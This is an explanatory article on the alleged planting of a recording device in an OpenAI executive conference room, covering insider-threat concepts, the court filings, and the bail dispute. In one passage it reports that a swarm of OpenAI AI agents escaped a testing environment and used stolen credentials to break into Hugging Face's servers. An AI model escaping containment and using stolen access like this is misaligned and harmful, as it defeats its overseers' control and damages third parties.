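# The alleged bugging of OpenAI and the insider threat at AI companies

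## The case in brief and what AI companies are trying to protect

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that its executives use. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. The charge, made public on 13 October, is that he used or tried to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. These dates come from the Department of Justice press release announcing the case, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The day after the announcement, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers had concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on the sensitive information their employees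 can reach.

Alfozan was charged through a criminal complaint, a sworn statement of probable cause that prosecutors use to charge and arrest someone. It is not a finding of guilt, and every account of what he did is still an allegation. He entered no plea at his first court appearance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), and he has not stood trial. Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

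### Insiders, hackers and whistleblowers

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use it, deliberately or not, to harm that organisation. This definition closely follows *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA counts anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge as an insider, including employees, contractors and repair workers with a badge.

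Some definitions of "insider" are narrower. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. According to the paper, the British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition for many years, then replaced it in 2023 with one that covers everybody who has access. Calling Alfozan an insider under the narrow definition means saying he did something wrong, while under the broad one it only describes his job, which OpenAI confirms he held from July 2025. The broad definition is fairer here because he has yet to stand trial.

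Some insiders do harm deliberately and others through carelessness. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for Twitter in the Middle East, was a malicious insider. He took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials, and a federal jury found him guilty on six counts, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. One of CISA's examples of a careless insider is an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists a new warning about exposing sensitive information through AI tools that the employer has not approved.

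The coerced insider acts knowingly but under pressure. An example could be an engineer whose parents live abroad, where the government threatens them unless the engineer sends it documents. CISA has no separate category for coerced insiders. The closest is the collusive threat, in which an insider works with an outside party, but that category doesn't distinguish willing insiders from coerced ones. In Security Magazine, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust lists "compromised" insiders alongside malicious and negligent ones, but security specialists often use that term for people whose accounts an outsider has taken over, and who may not know it.

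A background check looks for signs of bad intent, and it may find nothing in someone who is careless or whom a foreign service first approaches two years after hiring. Limits on what a person can reach work the same way whatever the motive, which is the simplest argument for them. The argument is stronger because, in Martin and Mercer's judgement, the most dangerous insiders are those whom a capable outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs.

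The general cost of insider incidents is easier to estimate than what they might cost an AI company. Security Today reports research, also cited by CISA, that put the average annualised cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million in 2023, and the average time to contain one at 81 days. These figures are not specific to AI companies, and they are a poor guide to the loss of a research result, where the damage depends on what a rival later does with it.

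An outside hacker starts with no authorised access and has to obtain some. For example, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An insider doesn't need stolen credentials. Martin and Mercer add that insiders also know the organisation and its security arrangements, and may have authority over colleagues. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson named insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states as separate sources of attack, but these can overlap, because a nation-state may well prefer to work through an insider.

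A whistleblower is harder to distinguish from a spy, because their actions can look the same to a security team. Whistleblowers disclose information, usually to a regulator, an oversight body or the press, to expose what they believe is wrongdoing or danger. CISA's list of harmful insider behaviour includes "unauthorized disclosure of information", which covers both. Only the purpose and the recipient differ, and people argue about both.

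OpenAI was in the middle of such an argument when Alfozan was arrested. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few specifics, and the public statements do not establish who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If so, restricting what employees may see also limits what outsiders can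 find out.

### What there is to take

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the research and training behind it. An employee or a hacker could send the weights out over the network, or someone could carry them out on a storage drive. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, and sending it over a steady connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours. A security team could notice a transfer that large and have time to stop it. But size is only partial protection, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and a fast data-centre link would cut the transfer to under an hour.

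An insider can also do damage without taking anything. Security Today mentions two other dangers from CISA's revised guide: insiders may alter a model's parameters (its weights) or poison its training data.

Source code, the programs that build and run the models, is mostly text and much smaller than the weights. Engineers need it to do their jobs. Someone could take it by uploading it to a private account, copying it to a memory stick, or photographing a screen, which controls on file copying would not detect. How much one person could take depends on how the company divides its code. According to AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights.

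AI companies also want to protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and research findings that let them train better models. Some of these fill long documents. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service, though the company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. But the valuable part of a finding may fit in one sentence, such as which of two training methods worked, or that an approach a rival is still funding leads nowhere. An employee can remember that sentence and repeat it over dinner or in a job interview, and blocking file transfers would not prevent this.

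Customer data includes what people type into a chatbot and what businesses upload for a model to work on. Bulk theft is one danger, but a single record can be enough for a government hunting for one critic. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes defendants who allegedly looked into certain users' accounts and passed on what they found. An employee whose job includes looking up accounts can read a record on a screen and pass it on by phone.

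The last thing AI companies are trying to protect is the plans they discuss aloud. Meetings in the room where OpenAI found the recorder frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, business opportunities and dealings with government, according to the complaint. The FBI stated in its affidavit that OpenAI's executives also used the room to brief government officials and business partners, so a recording could have captured their secrets as well as the company's. A conversation can leak through a hidden device, a phone left on the table, or anyone present who repeats it afterwards. An hour of speech compressed at 64 kilobits a second takes up less than 30 megabytes, so roughly 70,000 hours would fit in the space of that two-terabyte model. A company with excellent alarms for the movement of large files could therefore still lose the contents of every leadership meeting.

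In October, OpenAI said that it had, at that time, no indications of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data." That list omits research findings and spoken plans, which a microphone in an executive meeting room would be most likely to pick up. Later, on 24 November, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported a further allegation by prosecutors that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files.

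### What "tighter controls" can mean

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who may enter a room, open a file or use a system. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room, but after OpenAI found the recorder and installed a camera, the camera filmed him there. If that is true, a rule against his entry already existed but did not keep him out.

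Need-to-know is the rule that people get only the information their own work requires. Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* applies it to software processes and systems as well as to individuals, which is useful now that companies give AI assistants free access to their documents. In government practice, according to the *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, an authorised holder of the information decides whether someone needs it, so being senior or wanting to see it is not enough.

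Compartmentalisation divides projects so that people cleared for one cannot see the others. NIST describes it as a "nonhierarchical" grouping of information that controls access more finely than classification levels alone. Two engineers of equal rank and trustworthiness may therefore have access to entirely different information. If one of them turns out to be disloyal or careless, the loss is limited to that person's projects.

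Technical surveillance countermeasures are searches of rooms and equipment for hidden recording or transmitting devices. NIST's *technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM)* also includes neutralising and exploiting what a search finds. Specialists call the inspections "sweeps". FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* offers sweeps on behalf of the British government that also check a room's physical boundaries and whether the people using it follow security procedures. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) says a routine sweep found the recorder at OpenAI, which is plausible but thinly supported. The Justice Department says only that "OpenAI personnel" found it. Cross also writes that the company found the device with its own AI models, but OpenAI claimed only that the models helped it understand the device and trace its origin.

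These measures protect different things. Limits on copying can slow the theft of weights but don't protect conversations. A sweep may find a microphone, but it can't stop an employee who was invited to the meeting from repeating what was said. The main way to protect an idea that fits in a sentence is to let fewer people hear it. That is also the measure most likely to hinder research, which depends on people telling each other what they have found. "Tighter controls on employee access" could therefore mean one added safeguard or a change in how a laboratory is run, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second. The question is whether this case, together with the other evidence, supports tighter limits on what employees of AI companies can access, and if so, which ones.

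## What the court filings allege about the recorder

The public account of what happened comes almost entirely from the government, through the criminal complaint, an FBI agent's sworn affidavit supporting it, and the press releases that the Justice Department issued on 13 October. The complaint and affidavit have to show only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan has since pleaded not guilty to the one count against him and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. His lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him" and asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

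At a hearing on 17 November, Judge Vince Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports.

The complaint cites no footage of anyone installing the recorder, because the conference room had no security camera at the time. Its account of events before 5 October relies on computer logs, account records, corridor footage and the recorder itself.

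### August and September

Alfozan became a legal resident of the United States in September 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on a product team. Prosecutors allege that about 13 months after joining, he began asking one of OpenAI's internal AI tools about the company's offices. Such tools search a company's documents, calendars and messages for its employees.

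According to the BBC's reading of the complaint, the alleged questions ran from 17 August to 16 September. They covered building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars, where to find "leadership and exec", and where OpenAI usually met external partners. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also asked which rooms held six or more people. He allegedly asked the tool to list that day's meeting in "this room" as well.

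The evidence is a record of what someone typed while signed in as Alfozan. If the record is accurate, it is better evidence than a colleague's memory of a conversation, because it preserves the exact words and dates. It is much weaker evidence of his reasons. Any engineer might ask for a room that holds six people before booking a meeting. Asking where the leadership sits and where outside partners meet is harder to explain, because he was a product engineer who had no part in those meetings and had been in the job for more than a year. But companies move offices and people get curious, and each question on its own could be innocent. The question about "this room" would be much more damaging if he was asking about the executive conference room, but the quotation doesn't show which room he meant.

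Gioino goes further in describing the affidavit, saying that Alfozan chose this room because of the confidential meetings held there. That is an inference from the questions. It may well be fair, since OpenAI's leadership met in the room and only executives and their assistants could reserve it, but a jury would have to draw that inference itself.

Prosecutors say that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to get help with building, installing, testing and disguising an audio recorder, and with accessing it remotely. Investigators connect the account to Alfozan because it shared "multiple identifiers and attributes" with his own chatbot account, according to prosecutors quoted in *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (Markovic, 2026). Gioino reports that the overlap included internet addresses,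 and that the wife's account contained a reference to his.

The two accounts' shared internet addresses may show only that two people live together, since married couples usually share a home network and often share laptops and tablets. To attribute the prompts to Alfozan, prosecutors will need more evidence, such as proof of which device sent them and where he was at the time. The complaint does not charge his wife.

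According to the Justice Department, the account submitted prompts on 27 and 28 September that related specifically to the recorder OpenAI later found. They included its MAC address, a number that manufacturers aim to make unique to each piece of network hardware. OpenAI's staff did not find the recorder until 30 September. If the dates and the number are correct, whoever was using the account knew details of that particular device at least two days before the company knew it existed, which coincidence could hardly explain. This would tie the account very closely to the recorder, but it would not show which member of the household wrote the prompts.

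OpenAI put the installation at about 28 September. How the company arrived at that date is not public, but it may have relied partly on the device's firmware, the software that runs on it, which was compiled the same day. A compilation date comes from the clock of the computer that compiled the software, so it could be wrong if that clock was wrong. Even if the date is right, the device may have been installed on a different day.

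Gioino reports that security cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the conference room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. that day. He was there on other days too, but press accounts disagree about how many. Gioino counts 10 different days in September, while the Associated Press story that ABC News carried says he was near the room on a half-dozen occasions. Both figures come from the same complaint, and they can't both be right unless they count different things.

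The higher figure, ten days, would be nearly half of September's 21 working days. That could mean he was watching the room or that he worked down the corridor. It would help to know how often his colleagues passed the same cameras. If many of them also did so on ten days that month, his ten days prove little, and the four hours on 28 September would matter mainly because they coincide with the firmware. If hardly anyone else did, the footage would be strong evidence that he had the opportunity. Even then, it would not show what happened inside the room, which had no security camera.

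The dates may need revising. Prosecutors said in November that they had found on Alfozan's personal computer dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September (Pearl, 2026, *The Guy Accused of Bugging OpenAI Allegedly Captured Possible Trade Secrets*). The chatbot prompts about building a recorder only began on 24 September. If both claims are true, someone was already recording by other means before the device that OpenAI found was built.

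### The device behind the television

On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found a development board about the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper. Development boards are bare circuit boards that hobbyists and engineers use to try out ideas. This one was made by a company in Shenzhen and had a microphone, a tiny camera and a memory card. Pearl (2026), in *The 'Sophisticated' Bug OpenAI Found in Its Conference Room Can Be Yours*, identified the model from the Justice Department's photographs and found it on sale for $13.99. Pearl also found a video on the maker's website about turning one into a homemade wearable gadget.

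OpenAI called it a "sophisticated recording device", which is hard to defend as a description of the hardware. The phrase makes more sense if OpenAI meant the software, since the alleged prompts included requests for encryption and remote access, and customising a cheap board to do those things takes some skill or a chatbot's help. OpenAI also has an interest in calling the device sophisticated, because losing secrets to a $14 board behind the television looks more careless than losing them to a sophisticated device.

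The low price means that an insider would need neither special equipment nor a foreign intelligence service to supply it. The alleged act is no less serious for that, because a cheap microphone in the right room picks up the same conversation as an expensive one. Since anyone can order the board, its Chinese origin is poor evidence of who bought it or why.

The best-supported allegation is that there was a recorder in the room, because both sides can examine the device itself. If investigators recovered fingerprints or DNA from the board or its wrapping, those could also connect it to a person. But the device's presence doesn't show that it recorded anything. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, an exact duplicate that leaves the original untouched, and according to the affidavit nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files on it.

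OpenAI and the Justice Department both described the recorder's contents as encrypted, but the FBI agent wrote in the affidavit only that they "may have been", a difference that Gioino points out. Encryption can make files unreadable, but so can a damaged card or a device that wrote them badly. The prompts about encrypting a memory card make encryption the likelier explanation, provided that they concerned this card. In mid-October, then, prosecutors had no recording from the device that they could play to a jury. By late November the allegations also included video. According to Pearl, the device allegedly captured blurry pictures, mostly of the television's cables but at least once of Alfozan peering round the set to inspect it. If he did so before staff found the device on 30 September, its video would place him in the conference room earlier than any other footage does.

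### From 5 October to the arrest

After the discovery, OpenAI began working with the FBI, and by 5 October the conference room had a camera. At about 1:20 that afternoon, it filmed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television.

This picture is the first of the evidence published in October to place him in the room, and it doesn't depend on who was using whose account. It would be difficult for him to argue that he had never been there or had no interest in the television. *Fortune*, which published Gioino's article, captioned the picture as showing him "attempting to retrieve the recording device", but that is an interpretation. The Justice Department says only that he "appeared to look behind" the set. He could have been checking a cable, and it is not public whether the recorder or a substitute was still there. But an innocent explanation would require that, five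 days after the discovery, he entered a room reserved for executives and happened to check the very spot where the device had been.

On the same day, Alfozan left a bag unattended in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his identification and a second board similar to the first, and removed the board. He reported the bag lost and collected it from the lost property office around noon the next day. He then wrote that several things had been "stolen" from it: a credit card, about $500 in cash, earphones, a headphone, sunglasses and a power bank. The list, as Gioino quotes it, does not include a recording board.

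The second board is the closest physical link between Alfozan and the kind of device that OpenAI found. Prosecutors can also point to the chatbot prompts, some of which allegedly asked for help with "a second unit" and then "a third unit". They could argue that he didn't mention the missing board because he knew what it was and didn't want to discuss it. His lawyer could point out that thousands of engineers own boards like this one, and that a person whose cash and credit card have gone missing may not think to mention a $14 component. The bag had also been out of his sight, and if his report is true, someone had gone through it and taken things, which would make it easier to suggest that someone could also have put something in.

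A technical comparison of the two boards might be more informative than either argument. If both ran the same customised software, it would be very hard to believe that different people had prepared them. A blank second board would show little more than that he owned one. The allegation that the boards are "similar" could be true in either case.

Alfozan could evidently still get into the building on 5 October. OpenAI's statement does not make clear when the company first suspected him, so this may have been an oversight or a deliberate choice. Investigators often have good reason to leave a suspect in place for a few days, and the footage of 5 October exists only because he could enter the room. But the suspect also keeps whatever access he already had, and if he learns that someone has removed his recorder, he has a strong reason to start deleting evidence. Federal agents arrested Alfozan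 on Friday 9 October, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI had dismissed him by the time the Justice Department announced the case the following Tuesday.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The charge, under the federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511(1)(b)), is "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which can come with a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release after prison, according to Bot Mutiny.

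The offence has four main elements. The defendant must have acted intentionally, he must have used or tried to use a device, and the purpose must have been to intercept oral communications. The Act defines these as speech by people who expect, justifiably in the circumstances, that nobody is intercepting it. The fourth element is a link that brings the matter under federal law, such as the act having taken place on the premises of a business whose operations affect interstate or foreign commerce.

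The last two should give prosecutors little trouble. Executives talking behind a closed door in a room that only they and their assistants can book have good reason to expect privacy, and OpenAI sells its products worldwide. If the jury accepted that Alfozan built the recorder and put it there, it would have little reason to doubt intent, because a microphone wrapped in toilet paper and left behind a television is very unlikely to be there by accident. On the evidence published in October, the main dispute is over who built and placed the recorder, so it matters a great deal who typed the chatbot prompts and what the second board contains.

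The word "endeavoring" allows prosecutors to win a conviction without showing that the device ever captured a conversation. When they brought the charge, they had no readable files from the memory card, so they would have lacked important evidence under a law that punished only successful recordings. They also don't have to prove a motive, or that anything said in the room was a trade secret. A charge of stealing trade secrets would have required evidence that the information was valuable because it was not generally known, and that OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to protect it.

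Senior officials described the case in much larger terms when they announced it. In the Department of Justice's release, FBI Director Kash Patel described an attempt to capture communications about the company's "super intelligence technology", and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of safeguarding American intellectual property "from foreign threats". Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose office is prosecuting, called it a matter of national security and referred to people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint". His office assigned the case to its National Security, Cyber and Special Prosecutions Section.

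But the same release did not allege that any government was involved, as Bot Mutiny notes, and the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors have since pointed to Alfozan's contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family. By mid-November, they had not charged him with espionage. A conviction on the present count would establish that he used, or tried to use, a hidden device to listen to OpenAI's executives, but not whether he did so for a foreign state, for a competitor, for money or out of curiosity about his employer. The charge alone therefore can't prove that governments are planting spies in AI companies.

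The Wiretap Act also lets a private person record a conversation without telling everyone in it if he takes part or has one participant's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong (section 2511(2)(d)). This would not help Alfozan on the facts alleged, because he had no authority to join the meetings in that room and a device left behind a television records other people's conversations. The exception limits how far the case can be generalised, because an engineer who used his phone to record a meeting to which colleagues had invited him would be in a quite different position under federal law, even if he captured the same research plans.

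California law is stricter and generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. An employer can also forbid recording and dismiss anyone who breaks the rule. But the federal offence depends on whether the listener was part of the conversation, not on how sensitive it was. The exception could also matter for the files that prosecutors say they found on Alfozan's computer. If some of them are recordings of meetings he attended, federal law would treat those differently from anything recorded in the executives' room.

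### OpenAI's investigation

In a brief public account of its role, OpenAI said it had found the device in one of its offices, used its AI models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and referred the matter to the FBI. It also said the work had identified that "a specific employee had planted it a few days earlier". OpenAI stated this as fact on the day the complaint became public, but it remains the allegation that a jury will have to decide.

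It did not say whether a routine sweep had found the recorder, as Cross wrote. If a routine sweep found the device two days after its installation, that would be a sign that the security programme was working, while a chance discovery by someone adjusting a cable would be luck.

The account is vaguest about the models' role. In its statement, OpenAI does not explain which models it used, what material it gave them, or how much of the work its staff and any outside specialists did. "Understanding the device" could mean just identifying a circuit board from a photograph, which Pearl did on the evening of the announcement. Tracing the device to one employee is a much bigger claim. A model might have searched door records and camera footage for people who had been near the room, or checked the logs of the internal AI tool for unusual questions about executives. It might also have produced a list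 of several names that human investigators then narrowed to one. Nobody outside the investigation can tell how many innocent employees came under suspicion.

Gioino reports that it is still unknown whether the chatbot in the complaint was OpenAI's own ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI would have held the prompts itself and could have found the account by searching its records for the recorder's MAC address. That would be a simple and convincing explanation of how it traced the device, but it would also mean that OpenAI had searched its customers' conversations to investigate one of its own employees. OpenAI has not addressed this possibility. If the chatbot belonged to another company, investigators would have needed that company's records, and OpenAI's models could hardly have made the connection alone.

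The models' role may matter less at trial than OpenAI's statement implies. A lead doesn't have to be reliable if the evidence it leads to is sound without it, and a jury can judge the footage of 5 October without knowing what first drew attention to Alfozan. But if prosecutors relied on a model's analysis to prove something, such as the date of installation, the defence would be entitled to ask how the model reached its answer and how often it gets such answers wrong. Separately, according to Constantin, prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

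OpenAI's statement that it had no indications of Alfozan improperly taking model weights, source code or customer data also needs to be read with some care. The company qualified it with "at this time", four days after the arrest and while the FBI was still investigating. The statement covers only what OpenAI had noticed, which depends on what its systems record and how far the search had got. The word "inappropriately" may also exclude code that an engineer had proper access to but could later misuse.

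*Fortune* asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions to the internal AI tool had alerted the company before anyone found the recorder. OpenAI had not replied when Gioino's article appeared. The questions began six weeks before the alleged installation and ended 12 days before it. If nobody looked at them until after 30 September, the company had a detailed record of someone's interest in its executives' meetings but used it only to investigate afterwards.

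## What the bail dispute revealed about motive and foreign ties

The complaint gave no motive for recording OpenAI's executives. The first public evidence about motive came from the dispute over whether Alfozan should await trial in jail or at home. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on this twice in five weeks and reached opposite conclusions.

Under the Bail Reform Act, a federal judge has to release a defendant before trial if some set of conditions would reasonably assure that he returns to court and that other people stay safe. Prosecutors can seek detention on the grounds that a defendant is dangerous only if the charge is one of certain offences, such as violent crimes and serious drug crimes, and secretly recording conversations isn't one of them. So although prosecutors described the case as a national security concern, the legal dispute was about whether Alfozan would flee. The trial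 rules on evidence don't apply at these hearings, and most of what came out hasn't yet been tested by cross-examination.

### Detention on 19 October

In a memo on Sunday 18 October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had been "mere days" from absconding when agents arrested him (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby son. He also had savings from a decade of well-paid work and at least two Saudi bank accounts. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia under which it could demand his return if he got there.

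His wife and son left the day after his arrest. According to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, prosecutors say that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for them and that, after a cancellation, a Saudi military official booked them business-class seats to Qatar. The defence replied that the official was a relative by marriage. EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) adds that, according to the defence, the relative used his own money. If so, the second booking was a family favour and reveals little about the Saudi state, but that doesn't explain the first tickets.

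The defence said the family had planned the trip for ordinary reasons. Alfozan had booked it on 13 September, about two weeks before the alleged installation, and meant to spend roughly two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. His wife's permission to stay in the United States expired on 12 October, the day of the flight. He had lived in the country for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

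The booking date is good evidence that the trip was not a reaction to OpenAI finding the recorder. The trip and the recorder could still be related, because the alleged questions about executives' meeting rooms began on 17 August, almost four weeks before he bought the tickets. His wife's account went further than his lawyers'. She told FBI agents that she and her son were moving back permanently and that her husband intended to follow eventually, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案炸出猛料* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

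The same 凤凰网 article also reports the defence's argument that a man who meant to run would have done so ten days earlier. That count favours the defence, since he may not have known on 30 September that anyone had found the device. But if he looked behind the television on 5 October and saw that the device was gone, he then stayed in San Francisco for four more days. That is odd behaviour for someone desperate to escape, although he may have thought he could safely wait for the flight he had already booked.

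Alfozan offered to put up about $1 million, nearly everything he owned, and to accept home confinement and GPS monitoring. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover whatever bond the judge set, which seems to have hurt him. Tse asked whether the offer would hold at $10 million and said it looked like "a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A bond deters flight because the defendant loses the money if he disappears, so it deters him much less if a government will pay him back. Tse kept Alfozan in jail after finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

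The consulate's offer was a good reason to doubt the bond, but it is weak evidence of espionage. Governments often help citizens who are arrested abroad, and a rich government can afford to be generous even to an engineer who has never done anything for it.

### Release on 24 November

A different lawyer, David Rizk, entered Alfozan's not-guilty plea on 6 November and later asked Tse to reconsider. A judge can reopen a detention hearing if a party presents information that it did not have the first time and that is material to whether the defendant will return to court. In October, prosecutors had warned that their investigation "may result in additional serious charges". Rizk based his motion on what he said was their admission that they had found no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia.

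According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors answered that the defendant still had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" and that the defence was wrong to treat the investigation as finished. Tse sided with the defence, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

The judge set the bond at $1 million. Alfozan was to provide $500,000, and three long-term friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor, stay at his home in Millbrae, just south of San Francisco, and remain in Northern California, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

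Press accounts give slightly different reasons for the change. Deccan Chronicle, relaying the New York Times, reports that Tse thought a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify jail. 凤凰网 reports that he saw no imminent risk of flight. The Jerusalem Post writes that prosecutors presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. That is too strong, because they had presented quite a lot about ties, including the consulate's own letter, though they lacked evidence that the defendant had spied for anyone.

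The first two reasons are related, because a defendant who faces at most five years in prison has less reason to abandon his life in the United States than one facing a long sentence for espionage. In October the more serious charges seemed likely, but by late November prosecutors had not brought them. The friends' guarantee may also have helped. Alfozan had less of his own money at stake than he had offered in October, but fleeing would now cost people he had known for years. The Saudi government could in principle repay them too, so the new terms reduced the judge's earlier worry without removing it.

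The next day, prosecutors asked a federal judge to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan had as little incentive to stay as when Tse first detained him, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His attorney answered that he had complied fully with his conditions and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The hearing was due on 3 December. Prosecutors had moved faster against former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo. *Prosecutors block the pretrial release of Washington man* reports that they gave notice of appeal within 90 minutes of a release order and kept him in custody.

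### The audio files

Prosecutors' most important new allegation is that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". They say many of the OpenAI recordings involve discussions of "what may be trade secrets".

This and Rizk's statement that there was no new evidence of trade secret theft can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Prosecutors may already have had the files in October, so the files would not have been new. The words "may be" also suggest that nobody had yet established whether the discussions met the legal definition of a trade secret. And someone can possess a recording of a secret without having stolen it in the legal sense, which depends on what he meant to do with it.

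Rizk's wording is the defence's description of what prosecutors conceded, so it needs to be read with care. In the passages CNBC quoted, prosecutors objected to the conclusion he drew from the concession but did not deny making it. Still, if they found the files after the October hearing, his statement about trade secrets is hard to defend if its words have their ordinary meaning. Dozens of recordings of confidential research on an employee's own computer would be evidence for the theory, even if they fell well short of proof. The claim about foreign agents does not have this problem, because a recording on a computer in California does not show who, if anyone, asked for it.

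The dates are harder to explain because the recorder behind the television, allegedly installed around 28 September, can't have made the earlier recordings. There are at least three other possible explanations for those recordings.

Alfozan could have used his phone or laptop to record meetings he attended. He could also have hidden an earlier device. In that case, OpenAI would have missed it for weeks, and the recorder behind the television would have improved on one that already worked. Or he could have copied recordings colleagues had made openly, since many companies record video calls and use software to take notes. Copying those could break company rules, but he would not have intercepted anything.

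The wiretap law has an exception for participants in a conversation. His voice on a recording, or a calendar entry placing him in the meeting, could show that he qualifies. The exception would not apply if he made the recording in order to steal a trade secret, so his motive could decide whether recordings of his own meetings were legal.

The source of the September files also affects which security measures could have helped. A better lock on the executives' room, or a search of it, could have stopped a hidden device there, but neither would stop an engineer from recording a meeting his manager had invited him to. If most of the files come from such meetings, the recorder that made the case famous may have captured only a small part of what he allegedly collected.

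### Possible motives

Prosecutors have not committed to a motive. In their October memo, they wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both.

The suspicion of state espionage rests mainly on Alfozan's contacts. Prosecutors say that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, the last on 5 October, the day a camera filmed him in the executives' room. The royal, whom the filing does not name, was trying to recruit him for a new Saudi AI initiative. In May the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that on the day of his arrest he had an interview for a leadership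 programme run by the Misk Foundation, a Saudi nonprofit founded by the crown prince.

Prosecutors say OpenAI's executives met government officials in the room around the time the bug was allegedly installed there. This adds to the suspicion of foreign involvement, because a foreign government might care about those meetings more than a rival company would.

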